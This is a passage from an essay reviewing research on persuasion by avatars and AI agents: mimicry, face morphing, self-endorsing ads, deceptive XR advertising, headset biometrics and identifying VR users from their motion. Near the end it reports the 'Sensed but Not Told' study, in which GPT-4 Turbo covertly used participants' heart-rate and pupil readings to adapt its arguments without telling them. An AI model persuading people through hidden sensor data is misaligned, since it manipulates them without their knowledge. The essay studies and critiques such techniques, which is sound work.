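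Credibility ratings don't explain the choices either. On a seven-point scale, participants rated Thunberg (4.74) and the unnamed woman (4.69) as about equally credible, yet the Thunberg group had the highest score straight after the conversation. The whale got the highest credibility rating, 5.32, although she said the water felt much warmer than in her youth, which software can't have experienced. Zhou and colleagues found that people discount claims like this from virtual influencers. Perhaps people accept such claims from an obviously fictional character because they treat her words as a story. In their comments afterwards, 22 of the 97 people in the whale group mentioned affected animals, ecosystems or the whale's point of view, compared with one of 100 in the Thunberg group.

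### An experiment in which the avatar made no difference

In *Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025), 92 people talked to a simulation of themselves thirty years older. Participants described their lives and uploaded a photograph, which an image model aged. Claude 4 then wrote memories for the older self and generated its side of the conversation. One group typed, another heard a clone of their own voice, and a third also saw the aged face move as it spoke. A control group talked to a neutral voice.

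All three versions made people feel more connected to their future selves than the control did, with adjusted gains of 0.60 for text, 0.76 for voice and 0.74 for the full avatar. The three versions didn't differ significantly in these gains or in ratings of trust and persuasiveness. The researchers conclude that a compelling conversation matters far more than its format, but they had only 23 people in each group. An experiment of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a useful advantage for the avatar.

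The text group in *Future You* also saw the aged portrait, whereas the text group at MIT saw no character. The two results suggest that a picture matters and that a voice or a moving face adds little to it, but I would not put much weight on this comparison because one experiment measured shopping choices and the other measured feelings about old age.

Hamada and Gu have built a tool that takes the sound of a commercial voice assistant, such as ChatGPT, and uses features like its loudness to move an avatar's mouth. Researchers could use it to separate the effect of the face from that of the voice, because they can randomly give people a moving face, a still one or none while keeping the assistant's voice and software the same. Hamada and Gu have not yet tested whether the face has any effect.

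A more realistic face may also be a disadvantage if the agent's behaviour doesn't match it. Bailenson, Swinth and colleagues (2005) found that people had the weakest sense of being with an agent when its appearance was much more or much less realistic than its behaviour. A photorealistic avatar that stares and answers late might therefore feel less present than a cartoon.

### Copying the viewer's movements

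People tend to warm to someone who subtly copies their posture and gestures, which psychologists call the chameleon effect. In *Digital chameleons*, Bailenson and Yee (2005) tested whether software could exploit this effect. Participants in virtual reality listened to an agent present an argument. For some, the agent repeated the listener's own head movements four seconds later. For the others, it replayed a different participant's head movements, which were human but not a response to the listener.

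Listeners found the mimicking agent more persuasive, rated it more favourably and tended to keep it in view, according to *When computers mimic us, we love what we hear* (2005). The experiment involved 69 students and a 195-second speech about campus security, and the researchers excluded eight people who had noticed the copying, The Psychologist reports. If noticing the mimicry puts people off, excluding them made it look more effective than it would be in use.

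Mimicry can also make software seem human. In *Detecting digital chameleons*, Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008) asked pairs of participants to distinguish each other from a computer agent using only one kind of movement. When the agent copied their movements, participants identified the other human less often than if they had guessed, apparently because they took the mimicry as a sign of a human mind.

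The direction of the copying seems to matter. If Ruth tilts her head to her left, a mirroring agent facing her tilts to its right, as her reflection would, while one that copies her anatomically tilts to its own left. In *The Reverse-Chameleon Effect*, people talked with a digital human that copied their head movements after a two-second delay. Mirroring improved their view of the interaction, while anatomical copying made it worse. But mirroring may also be easier to detect, since people in the 2008 experiments noticed it more readily than other forms of copying.

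*Mechanical Chameleons*, a later pilot study with a social robot, did not find the same benefit. The robot copied people's facial gestures after four seconds, but this did not significantly affect its influence over their decisions. A pilot study can't rule out a real effect, and people may respond differently to a robot than to an avatar.

### Using the viewer's own face

Morphing software can blend two faces by matching points such as the corners of the eyes, moving them to positions in between and mixing the colours. In *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence* (2008), Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues used it to make politicians look slightly like individual voters. They tested more than 1,000 Americans in three studies over three years, including one on George W. Bush and John Kerry. The blending affected which candidate participants preferred, even though they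 did not know about it.

Voters also know a candidate's party and policies, and the researchers compared facial similarity with several such influences. Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them* argues that the findings also show important limits on how much a candidate's looks can affect an election. Manipulation is easier with an invented presenter. Ruth has never seen Joan before, so she has no original face to compare with a blended one, and she knows nothing else about Joan that might outweigh a vague family resemblance. But the experiments tested pictures of politicians, and participants did not talk to a blended face or buy anything from it.

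An advertiser can also show the viewer's likeness openly. Ahn and Bailenson (2011) ran three experiments on "self-endorsing", in which people see themselves using a product. People liked a brand more and had a stronger intention to buy it when its online ad featured them rather than a stranger, and photographs worked better than text. In virtual reality, people preferred the clothing brand that their own double wore to brands worn by others. In the third experiment, interactivity contributed to the effect, meaning that it helped when the virtual self responded to its owner. Ahn and Bailenson explain the effect mainly by self-referencing, in which people process information more readily when they connect it to themselves.

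Self-endorsement is a strange case for theories of authenticity because a message can persuade viewers who don't believe the scene is real. If Ruth sees herself in an ad, crossing a finish line in a pair of Harrows, she knows better than anyone that it never happened, but the ad may still work on her.

Later research gives this some support. *Self-endorsing in Digital Advertisement* describes an experiment with 63 people in which ads for unfamiliar brands worked better when they included both the viewer's name and picture than when they included the picture alone or neither. The Psychologist describes an experiment by Jesse Fox and Jeremy Bailenson in which people who watched their own double exercise became more confident that they could exercise too. Watching a stranger's double exercise, or their own double stand still, had less effect. This suggests that the double's behaviour matters,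 not just the novelty of seeing oneself. But a likeness can repel people. Albrecht and colleagues cite research in which AI avatars with participants' own faces seemed more uncanny than avatars with strangers' faces.

### Matching the viewer's gender

Lim and colleagues tested a much simpler kind of fit, matching a health coach's gender to the user's. Contrary to what they expected, a match did not affect how much people liked the coach or lead them to choose a healthier snack after the conversation. Snack choices leaned slightly towards the healthy option when the coach was of the opposite gender, but the difference was not reliable. Men also spent more of the conversation looking at female coaches than at male ones.

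The comparison involved only 40 people, 19 with a coach of their own gender and 21 without, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also matched every coach to the participant's ethnicity as closely as they could, so the experiment tested what a shared gender adds to an agent that already looks somewhat similar. It provides little evidence about the effect of similarity in general.

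### "Intellimorphic avatars"

Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, predicts that companies will combine these techniques. He uses the term "intellimorphic avatars" for AI agents that adjust their appearance, behaviour and tactics to make each user as receptive as possible. Such an avatar might choose its gender, hair colour, clothes, accent and mannerisms based on the user's past behaviour and live reactions, possibly including signals from the body. Rosenberg also expects "familial mirroring", in which the avatar's face includes some of the user's own features so that it looks like a relative. In "behavioural mirroring", which he also expects, the avatar copies the user's speech rhythm, gestures and even breathing. He wants governments to outlaw familial mirroring and tightly regulate behavioural mirroring.

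Experiments support parts of this prediction. Blended faces influenced voters, and an agent that copied users' head movements was more persuasive in a 2005 experiment, although later results for mimicry are mixed. Matching an agent's gender to the user's did not help in the one test with a modern language model. Copying a person's voice is now easy, but in *Future You* a cloned voice had no clear advantage over text. None of these experiments tested an avatar that keeps changing its appearance in response to the user, or showed that several small effects add up when one agent combines them.

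The full version would also be difficult in practice because, as with ads, Ruth alone gives the software too few responses to learn from, and she would notice if Joan's hair changed colour mid-conversation. A company would more likely choose Joan's face beforehand, based on how similar customers had responded to other faces. It could then adjust her wording and tone as they talk, which Ruth would be much less likely to notice.

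## Advertising placed inside virtual and augmented surroundings

On Ruth's phone, Joan appears inside a rectangular post that Instagram marks as sponsored. Augmented-reality glasses could show Joan sitting on a bench in Ruth's park, with nothing around her to show where the ad begins. In a 2026 experiment with 26 people, virtual designs on real products influenced most shopping choices, even for many people who knew the designs were virtual. Such advertising is still mostly a prediction. The display glasses on sale in late 2026 either show a small image or cost more than $2,000, and the VR ads users have described are mainly posters, menu banners and branded games.

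Researchers use "extended reality" (XR) to cover virtual reality, which replaces a person's surroundings, and augmented and mixed reality, which add virtual things to them.

### Why a virtual object can seem to be there

Distal attribution is the process by which the brain treats a sensation as belonging to something in the outside world. Rosenberg gives the example of a hiker whose walking stick hits soft mud a step ahead. The signals reach her brain from her hand and arm, but she perceives soft ground in front of her and adjusts her stride. Rosenberg argues that distal attribution separates true augmented reality from glasses that only display information. A virtual cup that stays in place on a real table as the viewer walks around it can become part of her mental model of the room, whereas nobody watching a film of a room projected onto a wall believes that the room continues behind it.

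The process can also go wrong without a computer. In a car wash, Rosenberg often feels his parked car roll forward, because his memories of driving lead his brain to mistake the brushes' movement for the car's.

Research at the US Air Force Research Laboratory between 1991 and 1994 identified what virtual objects need to pass as real. They have to keep their position in three-dimensional space, respond naturally when people handle them, and interact believably with real objects. Sight, sound and touch also have to be synchronised, and a delay of only 70 milliseconds between them could be enough to break the effect.

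Touch is the hardest part of making a virtual object believable. If a user puts a virtual book on a real desk and the book sinks into the wood, she stops believing in it. If the software stops the book at the surface, her real hand may keep moving below it, so she sees her hand in one place and feels it in another. Developers can hide some of these conflicts with shadows, matching light or a small jolt on contact.

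Sharp, detailed graphics matter less to whether a virtual object seems real than how the object behaves. People take the furniture in a dark room to be real even when they can barely see it, but if their leg passed through a table, they would know at once that it was not there. The visual flaws that help people spot AI-generated portraits may be a poor guide in augmented reality, because a plain object can be convincing if it behaves correctly.

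People sometimes act as if virtual objects were real. *Is It Real?* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 20% of participants in virtual reality sat down on virtual chairs without checking that anything was there. In another, researchers secretly replaced participants' live view of a room with a digital reconstruction, and no participant spontaneously noticed.

### Ads without a frame

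Rosenberg expects two kinds of advertising to exploit this. The first is the virtual product placement, a promotional object or event that software blends into someone's surroundings for a sponsor. In his example, a sports fan sees a passer-by wearing the jersey of the fan's favourite team, with an ad on it for a bar a few blocks ahead. Other people on the street may see something different.

During Ruth's morning walk, a placement might show her three runners wearing Harrows. She could reasonably conclude that local runners like the shoe. The ad would give her false evidence about her neighbourhood, even though it made no false claim about the shoe. Her neighbour might see the same runners in another brand.

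The second kind is the virtual spokesperson, a simulated human or other character that promotes something in conversation. Rosenberg predicts that shops, restaurants and gyms will use them to save on staff. A short film he describes, *Privacy Lost*, shows a family in a restaurant whose members each see a different waiter through their glasses. (The waiters are a fictional version of the adaptive avatars he predicts.)

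Most advertising has a frame, such as a commercial break, the border of a magazine page or a "sponsored" tag. In *The Problems with Immersive Advertising* (2021), Heller and Bar-Zeev argue that extended reality (XR) removes this frame. They describe immersive ads as "placement within the product", because the ad can be the experience itself. If a game's story calls for a car, the player might drive a sponsor's model, and a hidden auction like those used for online ads could choose which one.

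Sports broadcasters already do a mild version of this on television. They digitally replace the billboards in a stadium, so viewers in different places see different ads behind the same players. Viewers still recognise a billboard as an ad, even if they don't know it is virtual, whereas a runner's shoes don't prompt them to apply their persuasion knowledge. Rosenberg proposes making virtual ads look different from real things.

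It is uncertain whether immersive ads persuade people better than other ads. Heller and Bar-Zeev treat it as known that they do, and expect ads that use personal data and emotional triggers to become "effectively irresistible". Experiments on tailored messages have found nothing close to such an effect. The research on XR is also divided. *Identifying Manipulative Advertising Techniques in XR Through Scenario Construction* (Mhaidli and Schaub, 2021) cites a study in which VR ads did better than ordinary video at first, but people's intention to buy then fell significantly over time. It also cites a study in which flat banner ads performed better inside a virtual world than on a computer screen, and it describes the overall question as open.

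### Five predicted risks

Mhaidli and Schaub wanted to anticipate harms that the devices of 2021 could not yet cause. They studied existing headsets, ads and manipulative techniques, asked how someone might carry each technique over into XR, and wrote seven short stories about future consumers. From these they drew five risks:

1. **Misleading product experiences.** A furniture app shows a sofa in a customer's living room, but makes it brighter and more colourful than the real one. The customer buys it and receives something much duller.
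2. **Artificial emotions.** The US Army offers teenagers an exciting VR game about a soldier's day. A sixteen-year-old has so much fun that he applies to join.
3. **Targeting people when they are vulnerable.** An advertiser uses a headset's sensors to infer someone's emotional state and shows the ad when resistance is low.
4. **Emotional manipulation through hyperpersonalisation.** Software makes each ad for one individual, so that no two people see the same one. A dog lover might hear about a product from a fictional dog and a cat lover from a cat.
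5. **Distorted reality.** Glasses change what the wearer sees, for instance by adding a sports brand's logo to every T-shirt they recognise.

These scenarios are constructed, and Mhaidli and Schaub say that the set is not comprehensive. The scenarios make each risk concrete enough to study, but they can't be used to predict how common such ads will be or how well they will work.

The two researchers also distinguish immersive ads, which make people feel that they are inside them, from realistic ads, which people mistake for part of the real world. The teenager in the army story knows throughout that he is playing a game, but he wrongly takes the fun as a preview of military life. Someone who sees the same logo on every T-shirt is mistaken about the T-shirts themselves. Telling people that something is virtual would correct the mistake about the T-shirts but might do little about the teenager's.

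According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *XR advertising could be consumer threat if left unchecked*, Mhaidli and Schaub said that most of these harms were not yet real because XR devices were too limited. But simple versions of the first two risks did exist. *Anticipating the Manipulative Risks of Advertising in Virtual Reality* (Mhaidli, 2023) examined VR marketing that people could already download. In a basketball game, players could buy Gatorade to improve their quickness, accuracy or stamina. In another game, *Beat the Blitz*, the player passes out from dehydration while the view narrows and turns red and a loud heartbeat plays. These examples exaggerate a product's benefits or provoke distress, but they do so openly, inside something the user chose to start.

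### "Is It Real?": hidden ads and virtual logos

Wang and colleagues built working examples of deceptive content and tested them on 26 people wearing an Apple Vision Pro, a headset that shows the real room through cameras and adds virtual objects to it. Participants believed they were evaluating apps to help with everyday tasks. Each person did all four tasks in about 25 minutes, and the researchers revealed the deception afterwards.

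| Task | What the software added | What the 26 people did |
|---|---|---|
| Building with blocks | Copies of real blocks that started an ad when touched | All 26 touched a copy, and 22 mistook at least one for a real block |
| Choosing products | Logos, patterns and slogans on real goods | The additions influenced 22 or 23 people, depending on the product |
| Tidying a desk | Disguises over a bin, a cup and a file tray | 22 gave up on using the bin, 17 the cup and 7 the tray |
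| Walking between tables | Obstacles in the path | 23 walked around at least one, though only 3 took them for real |

The first task most closely resembles a hidden ad. Anyone who reached for a virtual copy of a block got a ten-second video ad. Four people touched the copies only out of curiosity or to check them. Of the 22 who were fooled, 10 made the mistake twice and 5 made it all three times, so discovering one fake often didn't protect them from the next. These results show only that the software can make people watch an ad, because the researchers did not measure whether anyone wanted the advertised product.

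In the shopping task, participants chose between two T-shirts, two notebooks and two canvas bags. The items in each pair were physically identical, but the headset showed an attractive design on the more expensive one and an off-putting one on the cheaper one. For example, one T-shirt had a Nike logo and the other had the word "Abibas". The virtual designs influenced 85% of participants for the T-shirts and bags, and 88% for the notebooks.

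In these percentages, Wang and colleagues counted people as influenced if the design clearly drove their choice or their explanation of it, whichever item they picked. The 22 people influenced by the T-shirt logos therefore include three who did not favour the Nike version. The study had no comparison group that chose without the designs. Wang and colleagues argue that people should split about evenly between identical products, but the prices differed, so most people might have chosen the cheaper one. Participants had almost nothing to go on besides the price and the designs, and they spent no money. With only 26 people, a result of 85% is compatible with a true rate from about 65% to 96%.

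The most important finding is that many participants recognised the designs as virtual and used them anyway. One explained that "even a fake pattern provides a psychological boost". Similarly, some people prefer a brand after seeing their own double use it, although they know the scene never happened. A less worrying possibility is that someone testing a shopping app treats a virtual logo like a picture in a catalogue, as a sign of what the shirt is supposed to look like. An experiment in which people spent their own money and took the plain shirt home would help to show which explanation is right.

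The obstacles had a similar effect. Twenty people walked around things they knew were virtual. Some worried that the image might hide a real object, and others found a small detour easier than checking. In the desk task, eleven people could tell that the flowers on the bin were virtual, but this led them to assume that the whole "flowerpot" was fake, and they never considered that a real bin might be underneath. Participants found touch a much more reliable test than sight, which fits Rosenberg's account of what makes virtual objects believable.

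No participant first suspected a hostile cause for the blocks' strange behaviour. The paper lists sixteen first guesses: seven people blamed a software bug, seven thought it was part of the experiment, one suspected a free app funded by ads, and one suspected a sponsor's hidden joke. The seven who suspected the experiment were right, and the cover story may have encouraged innocent explanations. Still, only two guesses involved a commercial interest, even though the blocks were playing advertisements.

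Wang and colleagues also conclude that the most effective deceptions felt the smoothest to use. Participants rated the virtual logos and obstacles as more plausible and less work than the other two deceptions. But success rates barely differed between the four, and the blocks, which deceived every participant, were rated among the less plausible. The safer conclusion is that a smooth experience gives people no warning that they are being deceived. The participants were aged 20 to 38 and came from a university mailing list, so the results may not hold for someone like Ruth.

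### What people think of such ads

People dislike obvious manipulation. In *Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios*, Meinhardt, Demharter and colleagues (2025) studied dark patterns, designs that steer people into things they did not mean to do. They filmed a walk through a German city centre and edited it into 13 two-minute videos of what smart glasses might show. One version contained only useful additions, such as directions and the weather. The other twelve applied four dark patterns to a restaurant, a pair of shoes and a passer-by. For example, the glasses used a countdown to urge viewers to buy the shoes at half price, and hid a woman's face until the viewer paid for an upgrade.

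Seventy-four Americans watched all 13 videos. Every dark pattern made them less comfortable and more likely to feel that someone was restricting their freedom. On a seven-point scale, their intention to use such glasses averaged 4.67 for the plain version and 3.14 to 3.64 for the four dark patterns. They reacted especially badly to the hidden face and to shoes that appeared in their shopping cart without permission.

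The participants watched on ordinary monitors and rated what they saw, so the experiment can't show whether the tricks would have led anyone to buy shoes. The tricks were also very noticeable. Together with the results of Wang and colleagues, this suggests a commercial problem, since advertisers have a reason to make ads harder to notice if people resent crude ads but accept subtle ones.

Mhaidli, Fidan and Schaub (2025), in *Intriguing, Concerning, and Questioning the Impact on Immersion*, interviewed 22 VR users, 14 of whom had already seen ads in VR. Many feared that ads would ruin the feeling of being somewhere else. One said that a mention of Clorox, a cleaning brand, would spoil the illusion of sitting in a spaceship. But several thought that fitting ads could strengthen the illusion. One said that a virtual Times Square would look wrong without billboards, and another preferred a real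 Coca-Cola sign beside a racetrack to an invented brand. A third was happy with advertising as long as it wasn't noticeable.

For these users, a "realistic" ad is one that belongs in the scene. That preference is reasonable in entertainment, but it conflicts with the need to recognise an ad as an ad. The Coca-Cola sign fits the scene and is still recognisable as an ad because people know what a billboard is for, whereas a branded drink on a virtual table may fit the scene without being recognised as an ad.

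Mhaidli's dissertation draws on 22 interviews with VR users. The interviewees worried most about ads they could not skip, and some imagined headsets that track the eyes to make sure people watch. They also feared that attractive VR worlds could sell alcohol to children or encourage compulsive shoppers. But many did not see manipulation as a serious risk. Some were resigned to it, and some had what Mhaidli calls an "illusion of invulnerability", the belief that it works only on other people. The shopping experiment gives some reason to doubt this belief, since recognising a virtual design did not stop people from using it. Both studies were small, however, and the interviewees were mostly young men recruited through VR forums.

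### What runs on headsets and glasses in late 2026

Advertising inside headsets had a poor start. In May 2021 Facebook, now Meta, announced a trial of ads in its Oculus headsets, and in June it said the ads would first appear in a game called *Blaston*. Heller and Bar-Zeev report that the game was pulled from the trial within five days because of a backlash from users.

In interviews, 22 people described the VR advertising they had come across, including banners in app menus, posters in worlds on the social platform VRChat, and avatar labels with the maker's details. Some had met other users who shouted at passers-by to buy cryptocurrency. The most elaborate example was a twice-yearly virtual market in VRChat, where companies promoted energy drinks, comics and cars. Visitors enjoyed it as a day out, but only one interviewee had bought anything because of a VR ad, a virtual avatar. Mhaidli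 and colleagues cite a count of more than 87 standalone marketing experiences in two app stores. As of 2025, they knew of no major VR advertising campaign.

Augmented-reality ads are more familiar on phones than on glasses. By 2021, IKEA let customers place virtual furniture in their homes, and Nike let them see virtual trainers on their own feet. In both cases, customers choose to point a phone at something, and the edge of the screen separates the augmented image from their surroundings. Glasses could remove that boundary, but the hardware is only beginning to allow this.

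| Glasses | Status in early December 2026 | Width of the display |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | On sale since September 2025, launched at $799 | About 20°, in one eye |
| Snap Specs | First deliveries to customers, $2,195 | 51°, according to Snap |
| Meta Orion | Prototype that Meta has never sold | About 70° |

The widths come from Rijo's *Explaining Orion* (2026), which gives Orion's as a diagonal. If the others are diagonals too, the Ray-Ban display covers about 70 centimetres from corner to corner at a distance of two metres, Specs about 1.9 metres and Orion about 2.8 metres. At that distance, most of a life-size Joan's body would not fit in the Ray-Ban display. Rijo notes that narrow displays suit small information cards, whereas a wide display in both eyes can make virtual objects appear fixed to a wall or table. In Rosenberg's terms, the narrow displays annotate the world,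 while the wide ones can change what the wearer believes is in it.

Few people own the wider kind of augmented-reality glasses. Snap began delivering Specs in the first week of December, to mixed early reviews (Hutchinson, 2026, *Snap confirms initial shipments of Specs glasses*). After a year with Meta's glasses, Sutrich praised them but found too little to do with them (2026, *I've used Meta Ray-Ban Display for a year, and I like them*). Meta is adding support for holographic avatars and launching the glasses in five more markets (Washenko, 2026, *Meta Ray-Ban Display getting feature updates including holographic avatar support*). Avatar support brings a virtual spokesperson technically closer, but holographic avatars are not in themselves advertising.

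As of September 2026, Meta had announced no advertising format for its Orion glasses, but two American trade bodies, the Media Rating Council and the Interactive Advertising Bureau, already have guidelines for measuring augmented-reality ads that cover wearable devices. The underlying rules measure an ad by how much of the viewer's field of view it fills. This measure works better for a floating poster than for a jersey or a pair of shoes, which may influence someone while filling very little of that view.

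AR glasses may affect advertising through the data they collect before they show many virtual products. In *Snap prices SPECS AR glasses at $2,195 ahead of fall shipping*, Rijo (2026) points out that cameras that recognise what the wearer is looking at give advertisers a new kind of signal, beyond the chatbot conversations that Meta already uses. Rijo also reports that Snap has set at least one limit by keeping data from accounts that users connect to Specs out of ad targeting.

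## Headset sensors as live input to a persuader

An eye-tracking headset can also measure pupil size, and software can pass such readings to a chatbot while it argues with the wearer. In one experiment, 24 participants rated a chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it secretly received their heart-rate and pupil data. The chatbot also had extra instructions in those conversations, so the data may not explain the higher ratings. There is much stronger evidence that sensors can recognise a person than that they can reveal what the person feels or wants.

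### What the sensors measure

| Signal | What it can indicate | What it can't establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | What someone looks at, for how long and in what order | Whether she likes it |
| Pupil size | Mental effort or excitement | Which emotion she feels, or whether the scene just got darker |
| Heart rate | Physical or emotional arousal | Whether the cause was an argument or a flight of stairs |
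| Head and hand movement | Height, reach and often identity | Her opinions |
| Voice | Her words, and often who is speaking | Whether she means them |

Headsets need much of this data to work. Infrared cameras follow the wearer's eyes so that the headset can save computing power by drawing a sharp picture only where she is looking. Movement data keeps the virtual room steady as she turns her head. Meta collects headset and controller positions to make avatars move realistically, and uses microphone audio to animate their lips, according to its privacy policy (Meta, 2025). The law scholar Brittan Heller argued in a talk that opting out is therefore ineffective (summarised in Digital Watch, *Lightning Talk #136 The Embodied Web*, 2024).

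Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 134 papers on the privacy of movement data in extended reality, including movements of the eyes, face, head, hands and body. Of the 62 papers that tried to extract private information, 49 tried to recognise people. Seven tried to infer mental or emotional states, and only three looked at behaviour, intentions or preferences, which advertisers most want to know about.

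### Biometric psychography

In *Watching Androids Dream of Electric Sheep*, Heller (2020) coined the term "biometric psychography" for recording people's bodily reactions and their causes to work out what people like and dislike. Ordinary biometrics, such as fingerprints, identify people. Heller is concerned about companies that already know who someone is and want to learn what that person likes, and she argues that biometric law largely fails to cover this use of bodily data.

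In her example, a player choosing a car in a VR racing game lingers over a red convertible, and their heart speeds up and pupils widen. Red convertibles and ads for car insurance then appear elsewhere. A fast heartbeat means little on its own, but because the headset displayed the car, it has an exact record of what the player was looking at when they reacted.

Heller repeats a description of pupil dilation as an "involuntary like button". This overstates what dilation shows, because pupils also widen at things people fear. Heller also writes that such data could reveal a person's sexual orientation, risk of dementia or lies. For dementia, she cites research in which performance in a virtual maze correlated with the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but a correlation across a group isn't enough to diagnose a single player. The signals she links to lying include those that polygraphs record, and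 scientists have disputed polygraphs' accuracy for decades.

Advertisers can profit from guesses that would be useless to a doctor, since a slightly better prediction can win an ad auction. But a wrong guess can still harm the person it is about, for instance if software treats her as anxious or ill when she isn't.

### Recognising people by how they move

The largest identification test used *Beat Saber*, a VR game in which players slice flying blocks in time with music. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a model on about five minutes of head and hand movement from each of 55,541 players. The model identified the right player 94.33% of the time when given 100 seconds of movement from other sessions, and 73.20% of the time when given 10 seconds. Patterns of movement accounted for 74% of the model's performance, and fixed measurements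 such as height and arm length for about 23%.

The game suits this kind of test because everyone responds to the same blocks, so the model can compare how different people make the same swing. Conversation is less uniform. *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion* (Miller, Nair and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of 183 people who attended weekly VR classes with group discussions and building tasks. After training on the first six weeks, the model identified people 49% of the time from about five minutes of a later session, and 78% from two full sessions. It reached 100% when the researchers tested it on other parts of the sessions it had trained on, using about five minutes from each of eight weeks.

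People become harder to recognise from their headset data as time passes, but they don't become anonymous. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues, 2026) cites a field study in which accuracy fell from 86% to 71% over time, and another that achieved 78.5% across five different games. Such percentages are hard to compare unless the groups are the same size because, as Ibragimov and colleagues point out, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing with two candidates but extraordinary with 55,000.

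Recognition is useful to a persuader because it can link a person to her past record. If Ruth joins a virtual running club under a new name, with a new avatar, her movements could link her to an old account and everything the software inferred from it. Both the headset's maker and other users could make this link, since other users can record how her avatar moves.

Movement reveals less about the kind of person someone is. For *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,006 *Beat Saber* players and trained models to sort them into two groups on each of 50 attributes. Random guessing would be right half the time.

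| Attribute | Players sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Height | 86.7% |
| Country | 81.7% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Income | 68.8% |
| Sex | 63.0% |
| Political orientation | 58.0% |
| Colour blindness | 52.0% |

The researchers conclude that movement "accurately and consistently" revealed more than 40 attributes. Forty-one results were statistically significant at the usual threshold, when chance alone would produce two or three, so movement clearly carries some personal information. But "accurately" overstates the result for political orientation, where the model was wrong 42% of the time. For measurements such as height, the researchers also usually left out people near the middle, who are the hardest to classify. Some results may also be indirect. Marital status, for example, is correlated with age, which is easier to detect from movement.

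### The feedback loop

Profile-based tailoring starts from data collected before the conversation. With live sensors, the software measures the person during the conversation, infers her state, changes its tone or argument, and measures again. Suppose Joan, as an avatar in Ruth's glasses, mentions the Harrow's $130 price, and Ruth's pupils widen and her pulse rises. The software infers that the price probably worries her, so Joan starts talking about the 30-day returns. If Ruth's pulse then settles, the software treats this as a sign that the change worked.

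Ordinary ad software gets too few clicks from Ruth to learn much about her in particular. Such a loop could ease that problem, because a sensor takes a new reading every second or faster. But even thousands of readings don't help if they measure the wrong thing. Ruth's pulse may rise because she is walking uphill and settle because she has reached the top. Software that learns to produce a bodily reaction may also get better at agitating people without getting any better at selling shoes.

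Heller and Bar-Zeev predict that software will swap products in and out of view while the user blinks or looks elsewhere, and measure the user's physical response to each. They expect this to reveal people's preferences for products, places and even politics within hours or minutes. The research they cite shows that people miss some changes made during a blink, but not that their pupil responses then reveal what they would buy.

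### "Sensed but Not Told"

For *Sensed but Not Told*, researchers at Adelaide University built a simple working system that used headset sensor data as live input to an AI persuader. They recruited 24 people aged 18 to 40 through university channels and gave them a VR headset with a built-in heart-rate sensor and eye cameras. Each participant chose four topics they had a clear view on, in areas such as education and the cost of living. They then had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued the opposite side in replies of at most two sentences. There was no avatar, so a face couldn't affect the results.

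In two of the conversations, the model received figures showing how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the latest turn, along with their resting averages. The researchers also instructed it to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its reply without mentioning the signals. In the other two, the model received neither the data nor these instructions. Participants wore the same headset throughout. They first had one conversation with sensing on and one with it off, in an order that varied between people. They then learned about the sensing and had one more of each.

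While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 on average with sensing on and 2.33 with it off, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Even the higher rating was slightly below the middle of the scale. After disclosure, the difference shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Participants also rated their agreement with each topic before and after the conversation. Across all four conversations, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 cases with sensing on (53%) and 12 of 46 with it off (26%). These counts exclude three conversations in which the participant started out neutral. The paper reports 3.20 times higher odds of moving towards the chatbot's position with sensing, but the share of conversations in which this happened only roughly doubled. In six conversations in each condition,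 participants moved further from the chatbot's view.

The average extra shift was 0.57 points on the seven-point scale, or about 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with a confidence interval of 1 to 18 points on the latter scale. The average is more than twenty times what personal data added in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment with nearly 77,000 people. Live signals may be more useful than a profile, but a study this small can detect only large effects, so it tends to overestimate the effects it detects.

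A more serious problem is that the sensing condition changed both the data and the instructions. The researchers had tested these separately before the main study. Judges read replies to 63 statements made by five other people and decided whether each reply seemed to adapt to the speaker's emotion. The table shows how often they thought it did.

| | With instructions to adapt | Without them |
|---|---|---|
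| With heart-rate and pupil data | 99.6% | 2.8% |
| Without the data | 15.1% | 7.1% |

The chatbot almost always seemed to adapt when it had both the instructions and the sensor data, and rarely did otherwise. This counts against the idea that the instructions alone changed its replies. But the judges rated whether they noticed adaptation, and nobody tested whether the model had guessed the emotion correctly or whether its replies were more persuasive. Perhaps any plausible numbers would have changed the model's manner.

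The main study's transcripts give some support to this explanation. With sensing on, 68% of the chatbot's replies in an average conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% with it off, and conversations were slightly shorter. Participants may have found the chatbot more persuasive because it made statements instead of asking questions, regardless of their heart readings. Researchers could test this by keeping the instructions the same but giving the model another person's readings, a control like the one in the 2005 mimicry experiment.

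The effect of disclosure is also uncertain. Persuasiveness ratings fell by an estimated 1.57 points after participants learned about the sensing, but they always learned about it halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could have contributed. Disclosure had no detectable effect on how far participants' opinions moved, though 24 people are too few to rule one out. One participant who knew about the sensing said they still couldn't tell how the chatbot was using it.

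GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model. A newer one might make better use of the readings, or might argue so well without them that they add little.

### What Apple, Meta and Google allow

Apple is the strictest of the three about gaze. According to Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025), the Vision Pro headset does not share eye input with apps, websites or Apple itself. Apps can get the approximate size, shape and movements of a user's hands, but only with permission. Apple has since made a narrow exception for gaze. According to an Apple engineer's reply in *Opening gaze data to streamer developers?*, visionOS 27 gives approximate gaze data to software extensions that stream VR from another computer. Apple reviews each extension, users must agree every time a session starts, and developers may use the data only for streaming.

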